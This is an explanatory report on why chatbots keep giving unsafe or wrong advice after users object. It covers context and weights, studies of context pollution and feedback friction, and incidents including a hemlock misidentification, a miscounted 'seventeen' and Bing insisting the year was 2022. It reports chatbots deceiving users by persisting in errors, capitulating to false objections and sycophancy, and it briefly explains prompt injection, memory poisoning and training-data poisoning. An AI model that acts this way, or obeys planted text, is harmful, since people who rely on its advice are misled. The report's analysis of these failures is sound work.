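# Chatbots that keep to unsafe technical advice after correction, and whether outside manipulation could cause it

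## How a chatbot receives a correction

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer written questions on almost any subject. Many people ask them for technical advice, meaning practical instructions on chemicals, plants, medicines, wiring, building work, engineering or code that can cause harm if they are wrong. Chatbots sometimes get this advice wrong, and when a user objects, they sometimes repeat the wrong answer or give another wrong one. The two questions here are why ordinary chatbots, which nobody has tampered with, keep to a wrong answer after a correction, and whether an outsider could steer a chatbot into doing the same in a way that anyone could detect.

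Both questions depend on what happens when a user types "that is wrong" and on who else can add to the text the chatbot works from.

### What training fixes in advance

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, which predicts how a text continues. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the model responds usefully to its input. Most of that training uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

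In one common kind of fine-tuning, people compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train models on documents of their own. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its model to have. Anthropic uses it in training and says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

Training on preferences affects how chatbots receive corrections because people like agreement. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how models respond to follow-up messages, cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traced models' tendency to side with the user partly to human judgments that rewarded it. A model with that tendency should accept corrections readily, and often it does, even when they are false. This makes it more surprising that models keep so many wrong answers after a user objects.

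All this training happens before the public uses the model. Praise in a chat does not change the weights, as Transformer points out, and neither does a complaint. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines as the weights "getting updated from deployment". The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports on a Princeton University framework that treats each user reply as a training signal and updates the weights while the system is in use. With the big consumer chatbots, the process is slower. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. A correction collected this way can at best have a small influence on a later model, because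 it is mixed with a great many other conversations.

### What the objection does

In an invented example, a user in the United States asks which circuit breaker to fit on a household circuit with 14-gauge copper cable, and the chatbot recommends 30 amps. The right answer is 15 amps, because with the larger breaker the cable can overheat long before the breaker trips. The user replies, "that is wrong".

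The model can respond to those words only as part of its context, which is all the text it reads before it writes its next reply. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* likens this to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a statement of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. When the user asked about the breaker, the list held some instructions that the user could not see, followed by the question. The software then added the model's answer to the list, and now it adds the user's objection.

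The software then sends the whole list of messages to the model again. OpenAI's guide for programmers describes each request as "independent and stateless", which means that the model retains nothing from the previous one. The conversation has continuity only because the software keeps resending it. A correction can therefore affect the next reply only as added text. The model calculated its first reply from its weights and the question, and it calculates the second from the same weights, the question, the recommendation of 30 amps and the three-word correction.

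*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on 20 facts, one after another, and then asked questions that didn't restate them, so any effect had to come from the changed weights. For comparison, the original model received the fact in its prompt, next to the question. A user's correction is also always text in the prompt. It can work while that text is there, but the model retains nothing from it once the text is gone.

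The model's input also still contains the wrong answer, "30 amps", labelled as the assistant's own reply, just before the objection. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write replies within 150 real ChatGPT conversations. A second model checked the replies for "context pollution", the spread of errors, inventions or habits of style from earlier answers into later ones. It flagged 104 of 729 replies, or 14.3%. In the most common form, with 39 cases, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier answer although the user had tried to correct it or had given new details. In one example, a user has code for one method of plotting complex data and asks for a different method. The new code keeps a setting from the old method, which causes a bug. When the earlier answer is removed, the model writes correct code.

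Huang and colleagues also took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories and replaced all the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared, which rules out length alone as the cause. The result is weaker evidence about how much the earlier answers matter, because a model can hardly carry over an error from an answer that has been removed.

A larger experiment suggests that a model's earlier replies have a modest effect on its later answers, on average. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks whose requirements arrived over several messages. They then replayed the user's messages with each earlier reply replaced by the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score across 2,973 conversations rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect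 varied considerably. They also picked 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. Replacing just one earlier reply improved the result in 63.7% of these, though most of the replacements they tried made no difference. The experiment shows that a model's earlier words can affect a later answer, but its figures apply only loosely to the breaker case because nobody was correcting an error.

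Deleting a wrong answer from the conversation does not fix the error if it comes from the model's weights. Tran collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice. When he asked them again in a new chat, without the earlier exchange, the model answered none correctly. The questions were selected because the model had repeatedly got them wrong, and the model is far weaker than a current commercial chatbot. Still, the result separates two sources of persistent error, the text of the conversation and the weights, and a new chat removes only the text.

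If our user opens a new chat next week and asks about the breaker again, the model won't have the correction unless the chatbot has carried it over. ChatGPT can keep "saved memories", which are separate entries about the user, and it can draw on past chats. But OpenAI warns in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, so last week's correction may not reach the new one. The correction can also drop out of a single long chat. When a conversation grows longer than the model can process, ChatGPT shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

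### Who can write to a chatbot

Operators and third parties can contribute to the context, as well as the user and the model. Many businesses rent a model from its developer and use it to build a chatbot, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. Anthropic calls such a business an operator. (OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls it a "developer", but in this report that word always means the company that trains the model.) For ChatGPT and Claude, the developer is also the operator. A third party is anyone other than the user and the company that runs the chatbot, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an email.

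| Where text enters | Who can write there | Can the user see it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, and through it the weights | The developer; indirectly, third parties whose web pages the developer collects and users whose chats it reuses | No | Until the developer trains or replaces the model |
| Hidden instructions | The developer and the operator | Usually not | As long as the product includes them |
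| The user's messages | The user; a third party, if the user pastes in someone else's text | Yes | The chat |
| The model's earlier replies | The model; an operator can also insert replies that the model never wrote | Usually | The chat |
| Web search results and output from other tools | Third parties, such as the authors of the pages | Sometimes | The chat |
| Saved memory | The user; the chatbot, from chats and other sources | In part | Until someone deletes or changes it |

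Hidden instructions typically set out what the product is for and how the chatbot should behave, and they can also affect how it handles an objection. For example, an operator might have good reasons to tell its chatbot to keep to the company's official guidance. A user who disputed that guidance would see the chatbot keep to its answer but would not see the instruction.

Web search brings text written by third parties into the model's context. The model issues a query, a program fetches the results, and the software adds them to the list of messages as tool output. Under the *Model Spec*, instructions in such output carry no authority by default, and neither do instructions in the model's own earlier replies. This rule does not settle which factual claims the model should rely on, and a search result is useful only if the model relies on some of it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models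 do not yet fully follow the document, and it lists among the risks that an assistant may be "misled by a third party", for instance by malicious instructions hidden in a website. Prompt injection is the general name for cases where a model follows a third party's instructions in text it reads.

Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, where much of the text comes from other people. If a prompt injection causes ChatGPT to save a lasting entry in memory, which is called memory poisoning, that entry can influence conversations in which the original text no longer appears. Users can inspect and correct what ChatGPT has saved, but OpenAI states that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete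 a memory made from it. A temporary chat in "Unpersonalized" mode leaves out memories and standing instructions, so it can help show whether they are behind an odd answer.

The weights are the hardest place for an outsider to reach and for a user to inspect. Training-data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the weights produce a chosen behaviour. Starting a new chat or clearing the memory would not remove that behaviour.

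A user at the breaker panel can't tell from the answer "30 amps" alone which cause in the table produced it. It could come from an ordinary gap in the training data or from a planted web page.

### Persistence, capitulation and repair

A model can fail in two opposite ways when a user objects to its answer. Persistence means that the user corrects a wrong answer and the model's next answer is still wrong, whether it repeats the old error or makes a new one. Capitulation means that the model abandons a right answer after the user objects. Users sometimes object to right answers because they have misunderstood something or read something false. OpenAI's August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* included clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

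A tester counts both failures by comparing each answer before and after the objection. Tran sorts the pairs into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, and right then wrong. In an invented example, a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions, receives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and objects to every answer.

| Before the objection | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
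|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 48 kept | 12 lost |
| 40 wrong answers | 10 repaired | 30 still wrong: 22 repeated, 8 new errors |

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, which is 10 of 40, or 25%. Persistence is the share of wrong answers that stay wrong, which is 30 of 40, or 75%. Capitulation is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, which is 12 of 60, or 20%. The 8 new errors are worth counting separately because a chatbot that apologises and switches from one wrong answer to another, such as from 30 amps to 25, appears to have accepted the correction, and the user may stop checking.

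Accuracy over the whole test falls from 60% to 58%, since the chatbot gains 10 right answers and loses 12. In all, 22 answers changed between right and wrong and 30 errors survived, but anyone who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the objections had hardly mattered. Very different chatbots can score the same 58%, as two more invented examples show.

| Invented chatbot | Repaired, of 40 | Lost, of 60 | Persistence | Capitulation | Accuracy afterwards |
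|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 12 | 75% | 20% | 58% |
| Almost never changes an answer | 0 | 2 | 100% | 3% | 58% |
| Gives way to almost any objection | 38 | 40 | 5% | 67% | 58% |

If *A* is the accuracy before the objections, *r* the repair rate and *c* the capitulation rate, then the accuracy afterwards is *A*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *A*)*r*. In the first example that is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.58. Objecting to everything therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *A*)*r* is larger than *Ac*. The repair rate has to exceed one and a half times the capitulation rate for a chatbot that starts at 60%, and nine times for one that starts at 90%, which has more right answers to lose. A good chatbot can therefore look worse than a poor one in such a test, because its accuracy falls while the other's rises, even if both have the same repair and capitulation rates.

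Real users object more often when an answer looks wrong to them, so the balance between wrong answers corrected and right answers lost in daily use depends on how well they judge. The percentages also count every answer equally, whatever is at stake, so a mistake about the breaker counts as much as a misspelt name.

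## What users have reported, from a misidentified poisonous plant to a miscounted word

Public reports of bad chatbot advice seldom include the numbers needed to calculate a repair rate. Each describes a single conversation, usually posted because it was alarming or funny. A conversation is evidence that a chatbot persists in unsafe advice only if the advice was unsafe, the user corrected it, the next answer was still wrong, and a transcript or recording lets other people check. None of the well-known cases clearly meets all four conditions, though one from January 2026 comes close.

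### The plant that ChatGPT called carrot foliage

Kristi, a YouTuber, told her almost half a million Instagram followers that month that ChatGPT had nearly killed her best friend. *Woman 'nearly died' after ChatGPT gave her incorrect advice over poisonous plant* (Rosemurgey, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on screenshots Kristi shared.

The friend sent ChatGPT a photo of an unidentified plant and asked what it was. ChatGPT answered that it looked like carrot foliage and gave reasons for its confidence, including the "finely divided and feathery leaves". It also listed parsley, coriander, Queen Anne's lace and poison hemlock as plants that look similar. The friend then asked directly whether hers was poison hemlock, and ChatGPT told her more than once that it wasn't. When she sent another photo, ChatGPT ruled out hemlock again because, it said, the plant did not show smooth, hollow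 stems with purple blotching, although the photo appeared to show them.

This was dangerous advice. *Woman warns people not to blindly follow ChatGPT* (Kelsall, 2026) cites the Cleveland Clinic, which says poison hemlock can kill anyone who eats it and gives some people a painful rash when they touch it. Kristi's warning that touching the plant can kill goes further than that. ChatGPT also encouraged the friend to label the plant as carrot foliage, assuming it might be growing in a shared garden at the school where she works. The label could have misled people who had not used the chatbot.

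ChatGPT's reason for ruling out hemlock would have been poor even if the photo had shown no blotches. Penn State Extension's *Poison Hemlock Identification* warns that the blotches can be faint in the plant's first year, when it grows as a low rosette. Stem hairs are a better guide, because wild carrot has dense hairs and poison hemlock has none. Poison Control's *Can Poison Hemlock Be Deadly?* places hemlock in the same family as carrots and parsnips, and lists wild carrot among the plants often involved in foraging mistakes. ChatGPT should have told the friend that a photo could not settle the matter and sent her to someone who could examine the plant.

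Press accounts conflict on whether anyone ate the plant. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* opens by claiming that the wrong identification led the woman "to consume a life-threatening meal", but later says that the consequences could have been terminal if she had not asked another person first. That makes little sense if she had already eaten the plant. Kelsall writes that the friend turned to Kristi instead of following ChatGPT's advice. Rosemurgey quotes Kristi crediting the friend with knowing "to ask me beyond what ChatGPT said". No account mentions symptoms or treatment. Almost certainly nobody ate the plant, and the headlines about a near-death describe what might have happened.

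The friend asked ChatGPT a question, and whether that counts as a correction is less clear than the headlines suggest. She had no way of knowing that the first answer was wrong. Most people who need technical advice are in her position, since someone who could confidently correct the chatbot would hardly need to ask it. Her question did contain the right answer, however, so the model had everything it needed to reconsider. The case shows a model keeping to an error when questioned, which is close to keeping to it after a correction but easier to excuse.

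Kristi put the photo into Google Lens, an image-search tool, which immediately identified the plant as poison hemlock. The friend then gave ChatGPT the same images again, in a different window on her phone according to Rosemurgey, or on a different phone according to Kelsall. This time ChatGPT identified the plant as poisonous at once.

With Tran's trivia questions, the errors persisted in a new chat, which suggested that they came from the weights. Here a new chat gave the right answer, which suggests that the model could recognise hemlock from these photos, and that it kept repeating the wrong answer in the first conversation because "carrot foliage" was already there.

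That reading is plausible, but a single retry can't establish it. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one chat and a wrong one in the next. The friend may also have worded her question differently the second time, after Google Lens had named the plant, or ChatGPT may have used a different one of its several models. Someone could have put the same photos and wording into twenty new chats, and into twenty more that already contained the wrong answer, to see how often ChatGPT misidentified the plant and how much the earlier answer mattered. None of the reports mentions such a test.

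### The number of e's in "seventeen"

The most widely shared case of 2026 involved no danger. In a clip posted on 13 September, a video maker who calls himself Husk asks ChatGPT, by voice, how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange. ChatGPT answers three, spells out the word letter by letter, and again gives three as the total. Husk objects that there are four, and ChatGPT repeats its answer. After spelling out all four e's for about the fifth time, it says "Alright" and falls silent. When Husk asks whether it now agrees, it replies, "No, it's still three."

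Viewers' comments in The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026) suggest that ChatGPT, while counting aloud, reaches another e but doesn't increase the total, saying "E, that's still three."

The miscounted word is much clearer evidence of persistence than the misidentified plant. In the video, the user states the right answer several times, and each time the model gives the wrong one again. Anyone who can spell can verify the error.

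The clip also shows that a user may not know which model they are talking to. ChatGPT said its underlying model was GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice was an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a more powerful one, but it had not done so in this conversation.

"Older" is relative here, because GPT-Live-1 had been available to the public for only about two months. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who had tried it before its release, noted its launch in July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* contrasts it with the original ChatGPT Voice, which used a chain of three models, including one that transcribed the user's speech and passed the text to a language model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that GPT-Live-1 can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search, deeper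 reasoning or more complex work, GPT-Live-1 sends it to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch) in the background and keeps talking while it waits.

In this design, one model has to judge whether a question is too hard for it. Counting the letters in a word looks easy, which may be why GPT-Live-1 handled it alone. Husk then asked the OpenAI employee why a user's objection would not make the system hand the question over, and the employee called this a "good point". Husk's corrections had gone back to the model that made the mistake. Handing disputed questions to a stronger model seems sensible, though that model would presumably also receive the earlier conversation, including several statements that the answer is three. The employee's explanation also does not show that GPT-6 would have counted correctly.

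Even a simple question about how many letters a word has can be hard for a language model, because it receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, often whole words or common parts of words, and replaces each with a number. A common word such as "seventeen" may become one or two tokens, and their numbers don't show which letters they contain. To answer, the model needs to have learned the spelling from its training data, for example from texts that spell words out. It then has to count the letters, which is a separate task.

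Spelling the word out should help, because each letter then enters the context as a separate chunk. A model that works directly from sound gets no letters from the user unless someone spells the word. The spoken word also has three vowel sounds for its four e's, which might have favoured the answer three, though that is a guess.

Chunking explains the first mistake better than the ones that followed. By the time Husk objected, ChatGPT had spelled out the word, so the conversation contained all four e's as well as its answer of three. In the plant conversation, ChatGPT similarly named the correct distinguishing mark of hemlock and then denied that the photo showed it. In both cases, it stated the relevant fact and still gave an answer that contradicted it, so a user who supplies more facts may not get a better answer.

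Husk has a record of provoking chatbots, according to The Poke, so he is not a typical user. The Poke's *This video of ChatGPT insisting that 'December' is spelt with X* (2026) covers a clip he posted in April, before GPT-Live. Willison says the previous voice mode used a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so Husk drew absurd claims about spelling from two generations of voice model. Some viewers posted similar results, including one from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Outsiders can't tell how many conversations Husk recorded in which ChatGPT counted and spelled correctly, and viewers who got the right spelling had little reason to post it.

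Before recording, a user could also tell ChatGPT in standing instructions to defend a wrong answer, and a viewer could not rule this out from the video alone. Nothing suggests that Husk did this, and the OpenAI employee treated the clip as a real failure.

Publicity can also change the value of a famous example as evidence. For months users had mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and some had made it spell out the word and still got the wrong count. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT sait enfin combien il y a de "r" dans le mot "fraise"*. A user soon replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found only one r in "cranberry", which has three.

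The French technology site suspects that OpenAI merely patched the one word. The screenshot doesn't prove that, because a model can count correctly in one word and wrongly in another without any patch. It does show why repeating a notorious question is a weak test, since the developer may have corrected only the example that everybody tries. To find out whether the weakness is still there, a tester has to use words that never made the news.

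### Bing's dispute about the year

Chatbots were contradicting users about checkable facts well before voice models took their present form. In February 2023, within days of Microsoft opening its new Bing chatbot to a first group of users, one of them asked for showtimes of *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had reached cinemas in December 2022. Screenshots that spread on Reddit and Twitter show Bing answering that the film was not out yet. When the user asked for the date, Bing correctly gave it as 12 February 2023, then claimed that this was before 16 December 2022.

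When the user objected, Bing claimed that the year was 2022. The user's phone showed 2023, but Bing suggested that the phone was faulty. It then called the user rude and asked for an apology. Bing showed both forms of persistence, first replacing one wrong answer with another and then repeating the new one. Again, one of the chatbot's own replies contained the correct date, which should have settled the dispute.

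Microsoft said that month that very long chats could confuse the model, and it limited each conversation to five exchanges. A short limit leaves less earlier text in the chat, which should help if the model repeats an error because of its previous wrong answers. But the dispute about the film began within the first few messages, so chat length can't be the whole explanation. The limit stopped users from arguing for long, whether or not it made the model better at accepting corrections.

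### Errors that nobody had to argue about

Chatbots sometimes withdraw dangerous advice when the user objects. In 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots of a chat about cleaning bins, in which ChatGPT suggested a mixture containing bleach and, optionally, vinegar. The two together release chlorine gas. When the user pointed out the mistake, ChatGPT immediately withdrew the advice, thanked the user and explained the danger.

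The model fully corrected its advice, and its explanation shows that it could produce the relevant chemistry once someone had raised the problem. The plant case differs in at least two ways. The Reddit user knew the answer and stated it, while Kristi's friend could only ask. Also, the danger of mixing bleach with vinegar is general knowledge, whereas the hemlock had to be recognised in a photograph. Two anecdotes are not enough to show which difference mattered more. The correction also offers limited reassurance, because a user who didn't already know the chemistry would have had no reason to object.

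The most serious injury in this group of cases has no accompanying chat record. In 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk on a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had for three months replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal upper limit of 7.3. He had bromism, a now rare form of poisoning that can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital.

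The doctors did not have his chat logs. Based on the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 about replacing chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Their test makes the man's account credible, since it shows that the system could mention bromide as a substitute, but it cannot show what ChatGPT told him. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, and an answer about cleaning would be harmless until someone applied it to food. The doctors documented the poisoning in detail, but they could not establish whether the man had questioned the advice or, if he did, how ChatGPT had replied. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether chatbots keep to unsafe advice after correction, although it is the only one here in which a chatbot's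 advice appears to have put someone in hospital.

Waterline Development, a desalination startup, had to choose between carbon cloth and cast carbon for the electrodes its product uses to remove dissolved salt from water. Briefly's *Water company spins out homegrown AI after LLMs failed it* quotes the company's interview with the technology news site The Register, in which it said it had read academic papers and used Grok and ChatGPT "to validate our findings". The team chose carbon cloth, then spent four months and $200,000 finding out that the material would not work beyond a pilot plant. The cloth conducted poorly, wore out too soon and retained water in a way that interfered with removing the salt.

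According to the company, the models had combined figures from different papers and fields, such as the lifespan of a carbon electrode in a capacitor, into something plausible. Such an error is harder to catch than a wrong breaker size, because each number may be right in the paper it comes from. A reader who checks the citations one at a time can miss that a number has been applied to a device that works under different conditions.

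But the chatbots were not the only reason Waterline chose carbon cloth. It was also commercially available and widely used by researchers, including in the Stanford dissertation on which the company had based its first prototypes. The chatbots seem to have confirmed a choice that the team was already inclined to make. Nothing in the interview suggests that anyone told them they were wrong, so the case shows that confident chatbot advice can be costly, but not whether the chatbots would have kept to it after correction.

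Waterline's reported $200,000 loss may well be accurate, but publicising it also helps the company sell its own product. According to daily.dev's *Water company spins out homegrown AI after LLMs failed it*, Waterline went on to build Rozum, a system that runs several AI models in parallel and checks their claims, and has since turned it into a separate business. Rozum's checker reportedly flagged unsupported claims in 76.2% of the answers it examined from leading models, but that figure comes from the company's own product and depends on what the checker treats as unsupported.

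### When the operator knows about the error

When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction affects only that conversation. A report to the operator should have a wider effect, because the operator can change the chatbot's hidden instructions, alter the documents it draws on, or switch it off.

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's technology, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was wrongly telling them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city.

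The Markup also repeated a question, a step missing from most incident reports. Ten members of its staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer, although the chatbot had answered correctly at least once before. This suggests a stable fault rather than an unlucky choice of words, so starting a new chat, which helped Kristi's friend, would probably not have helped a New York landlord.

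The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it was getting some answers wrong and defended the decision to improve it while the public used it. Days after the first report, the Associated Press was still getting bad answers, including that restaurants could serve cheese a rat had bitten, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and told its customers. In January 2026, nearly two years later, The Markup reported that Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut the chatbot down as part of an effort to save money.

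Unlike the failure in the "seventeen" video, this one lay in the operator's decision to keep offering a service it knew to be unreliable. The journalists did not need to argue with the chatbot, and most of their criticism went to the city in news articles, so the model never received it. A business owner who asks about tips gets the same wrong answer whether the model ignores a correction or nobody passes it on. But the two problems need different remedies, because a model that responded perfectly to objections would still have misled every owner who did not know enough to object.

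### What a collection of incidents can establish

| Case | Was the advice unsafe? | Did anyone correct it? | Did the error persist? | What record exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison hemlock, January 2026 | Yes | Only by asking whether it was hemlock | Yes, until a new chat | Screenshots |
| "Seventeen", September 2026 | No | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Video |
| Bing and the year, February 2023 | No | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, with a repeated error and a new one | Screenshots |
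| Bleach and vinegar, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Screenshots |
| Bromide poisoning, 2025 | Yes, if ChatGPT suggested bromide for food | Unknown | Unknown | Medical report, no chat log |
| Waterline's electrode | Costly rather than dangerous | Not as far as the interview shows | Unknown | Interview, no transcript |
| New York City's chatbot, 2023–2026 | Yes, legally | Journalists reported it publicly | Yes, across many chats | Answers that journalists published |

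Only the hemlock case combines dangerous advice with something like persistence, and the only evidence for it is one person's screenshots. The two clearest examples of a chatbot persisting in an error involve a spelling and a date. The clearest case of physical injury has no transcript, and in the clearest case of someone correcting dangerous advice, the chatbot accepted the correction at once. These cases should not be combined as evidence of a chatbot that gives lethal advice and defends it against every objection.

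Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, groups news articles and other reports by the event they describe, and the OECD, an international economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. These collections help researchers find a case and compare accounts of it. In the hemlock case, comparing accounts exposes the doubtful claim about a meal. But a database is only as reliable as the reports it collects, and several articles about one event do not amount to several pieces of evidence. The press reports on the hemlock, for example, all go back to Kristi's posts.

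People also choose what to report. They are unlikely to post a video of a chatbot spelling "seventeen" correctly, and they don't report wrong advice that they never notice. Published cases therefore overrepresent obvious errors and users who object to them, and leave out most of the errors that go unnoticed, which may be more dangerous. They also tend to leave out cases where a chatbot gives up a correct answer because a user disagrees. This can do as much harm as keeping to a wrong answer, but a user who wins the argument has little reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

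Screenshots are also an incomplete record, because they show only the messages that someone chose to capture. To find the cause of an error, an investigator would also need to know the exact model and the rest of its context. In the "seventeen" video, even the model's name was wrong, and someone from OpenAI had to correct it. Nobody alleges in these reports that an outsider manipulated the chatbot, as people have in other incidents, but a screenshot could rarely rule it out.

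The last weakness is that nobody knows how many conversations the incident reports come from, and collecting more reports would not fix this. Suppose that users correct 1,000 wrong answers from one chatbot and 100 stay wrong, while users of a second chatbot correct only 200 and 100 stay wrong. The first chatbot keeps to its wrong answer after 10% of corrections and the second after 50%. If one in every hundred of these failures ends up online, each chatbot adds a single case to the database, and they look equally bad. To tell them apart, someone has to count the corrections that worked as well as those that failed.

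## An experiment that gave models near-perfect feedback

A correction can fail in an ordinary chat because the user explained the mistake badly or did not know the right answer. To rule this out as far as possible, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), mostly from Johns Hopkins University, had a second model write the corrections in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* and gave it the correct answers. They also counted the corrections that worked. The models being corrected fixed many of their errors within a few rounds, then stopped improving while other errors remained. The team called this shortfall "feedback friction".

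### The loop

The model under test, called the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a feedback model reads the question, the solver's attempts and the correct answer, and explains the mistake. The solver then tries again with the question, all its earlier answers and all the feedback in its context. The loop ends when the solver answers correctly or after ten rounds.

Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. The simplest was a fixed message that the answer was incorrect and the solver should try again. At the second level, the solver received the correct answer and wrote an explanation of its mistake, then tried again with the explanation but without the answer. The most detailed feedback came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, whose explanations were about as good as those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in the team's internal tests.

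The team instructed the feedback model not to reveal the answer, and a program blanked out any final answer it detected in the text. On a maths problem, the solver might read the whole line of reasoning with only the last number missing. Unlike the solver, ChatGPT was told the right answer when Husk said that "seventeen" has four e's. Other researchers have tested how much it helps to state the right answer.

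The five solvers were Meta's Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They worked through nine sets of questions.

| Task | Content | What the feedback model had |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | Answer and full solution |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | Answer and full solution |
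| GPQA | Advanced science, four options | Answer and full solution |
| MMLU | Many academic subjects, four options | Answer only |
| MMLU Pro | A harder version with up to ten options | Answer only |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | Answer only |
| PopQA | Facts about more and less famous subjects | Answer only |
| Five-digit multiplication | For example, 78,934 × 62,851 | Answer and working |
| Hexadecimal multiplication | Five-digit numbers in base 16 | Answer and working |

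In the last task, the numbers look ordinary but follow different rules. In base 16, for instance, 7 times 5 is 23, meaning two sixteens plus three. A solver that uses the multiplication it learned in training will get the answer wrong.

### What counts as a perfect score

Jiang and colleagues compare each solver with a "target accuracy", the score of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback it received. This target may be below 100%, because some of the feedback is bad. They give no formula, but the analysis of remaining errors they refer to suggests one. If *A* is the accuracy after the last round and *q* is the share of remaining errors for which the feedback was good, the target would be *A* + (1 − *A*)*q*. Suppose a solver ends with 90 right answers out of 100, and 7 of the 10 failures had received good feedback. The target is then 97%, and the solver is 7 points short. If this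 reconstruction is right, the size of the gap depends on who judges whether the feedback was good.

The loop in this experiment stops as soon as an answer is right. Nobody challenges a correct answer, so the capitulation rate is zero by design and a solver's accuracy can't fall. The repair rate is therefore the accuracy gained divided by the share of answers that were wrong at first. Even a chatbot that gives way to almost any objection could do very well here.

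### Fast gains, then a plateau

Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then much more slowly. Even the best models finished 15 to 25% below their targets on AIME and 3 to 8% below them on GPQA. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started at around 50% on AIME, compared with 20 to 35% for the others, but it also levelled off.

The AIME figures come from very few questions. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so a gap of 15 to 25 percentage points is roughly five to seven problems. The GPQA set had 198 questions, and the gap there is between 6 and 16 questions.

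An appendix to the paper gives enough data to calculate how many errors the feedback repaired. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. The table covers the hardest group, which the model got right at most about one time in ten, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Task | Hardest questions | Wrong at first | Repaired within ten rounds | Still wrong |
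|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58 | 56 | 45 (80%) | 11 |
| TriviaQA | 122 | 117 | 87 (74%) | 30 |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 342 | 245 (72%) | 97 |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 235 | 157 (67%) | 78 |

Feedback fixed most of the errors on questions that Llama 3.3 could almost never answer alone, a better result than the paper's emphasis on resistance might suggest. But between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers remained wrong after repeated explanations from a model that had the answer key, and few users would have the patience or knowledge to give ten rounds of feedback.

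Telling a model only that its answer was wrong was the weakest of the three kinds of feedback, and detailed explanations worked much better. Llama 4 Maverick ended with about 14 of the 30 AIME problems right when it was told only that it was wrong, and 22 when it got explanations from GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA, its score rose from about 86% to 96.5%, leaving 7 questions unsolved instead of 28. Scout gained even more, with increases of 33 percentage points on AIME and 13 on GPQA.

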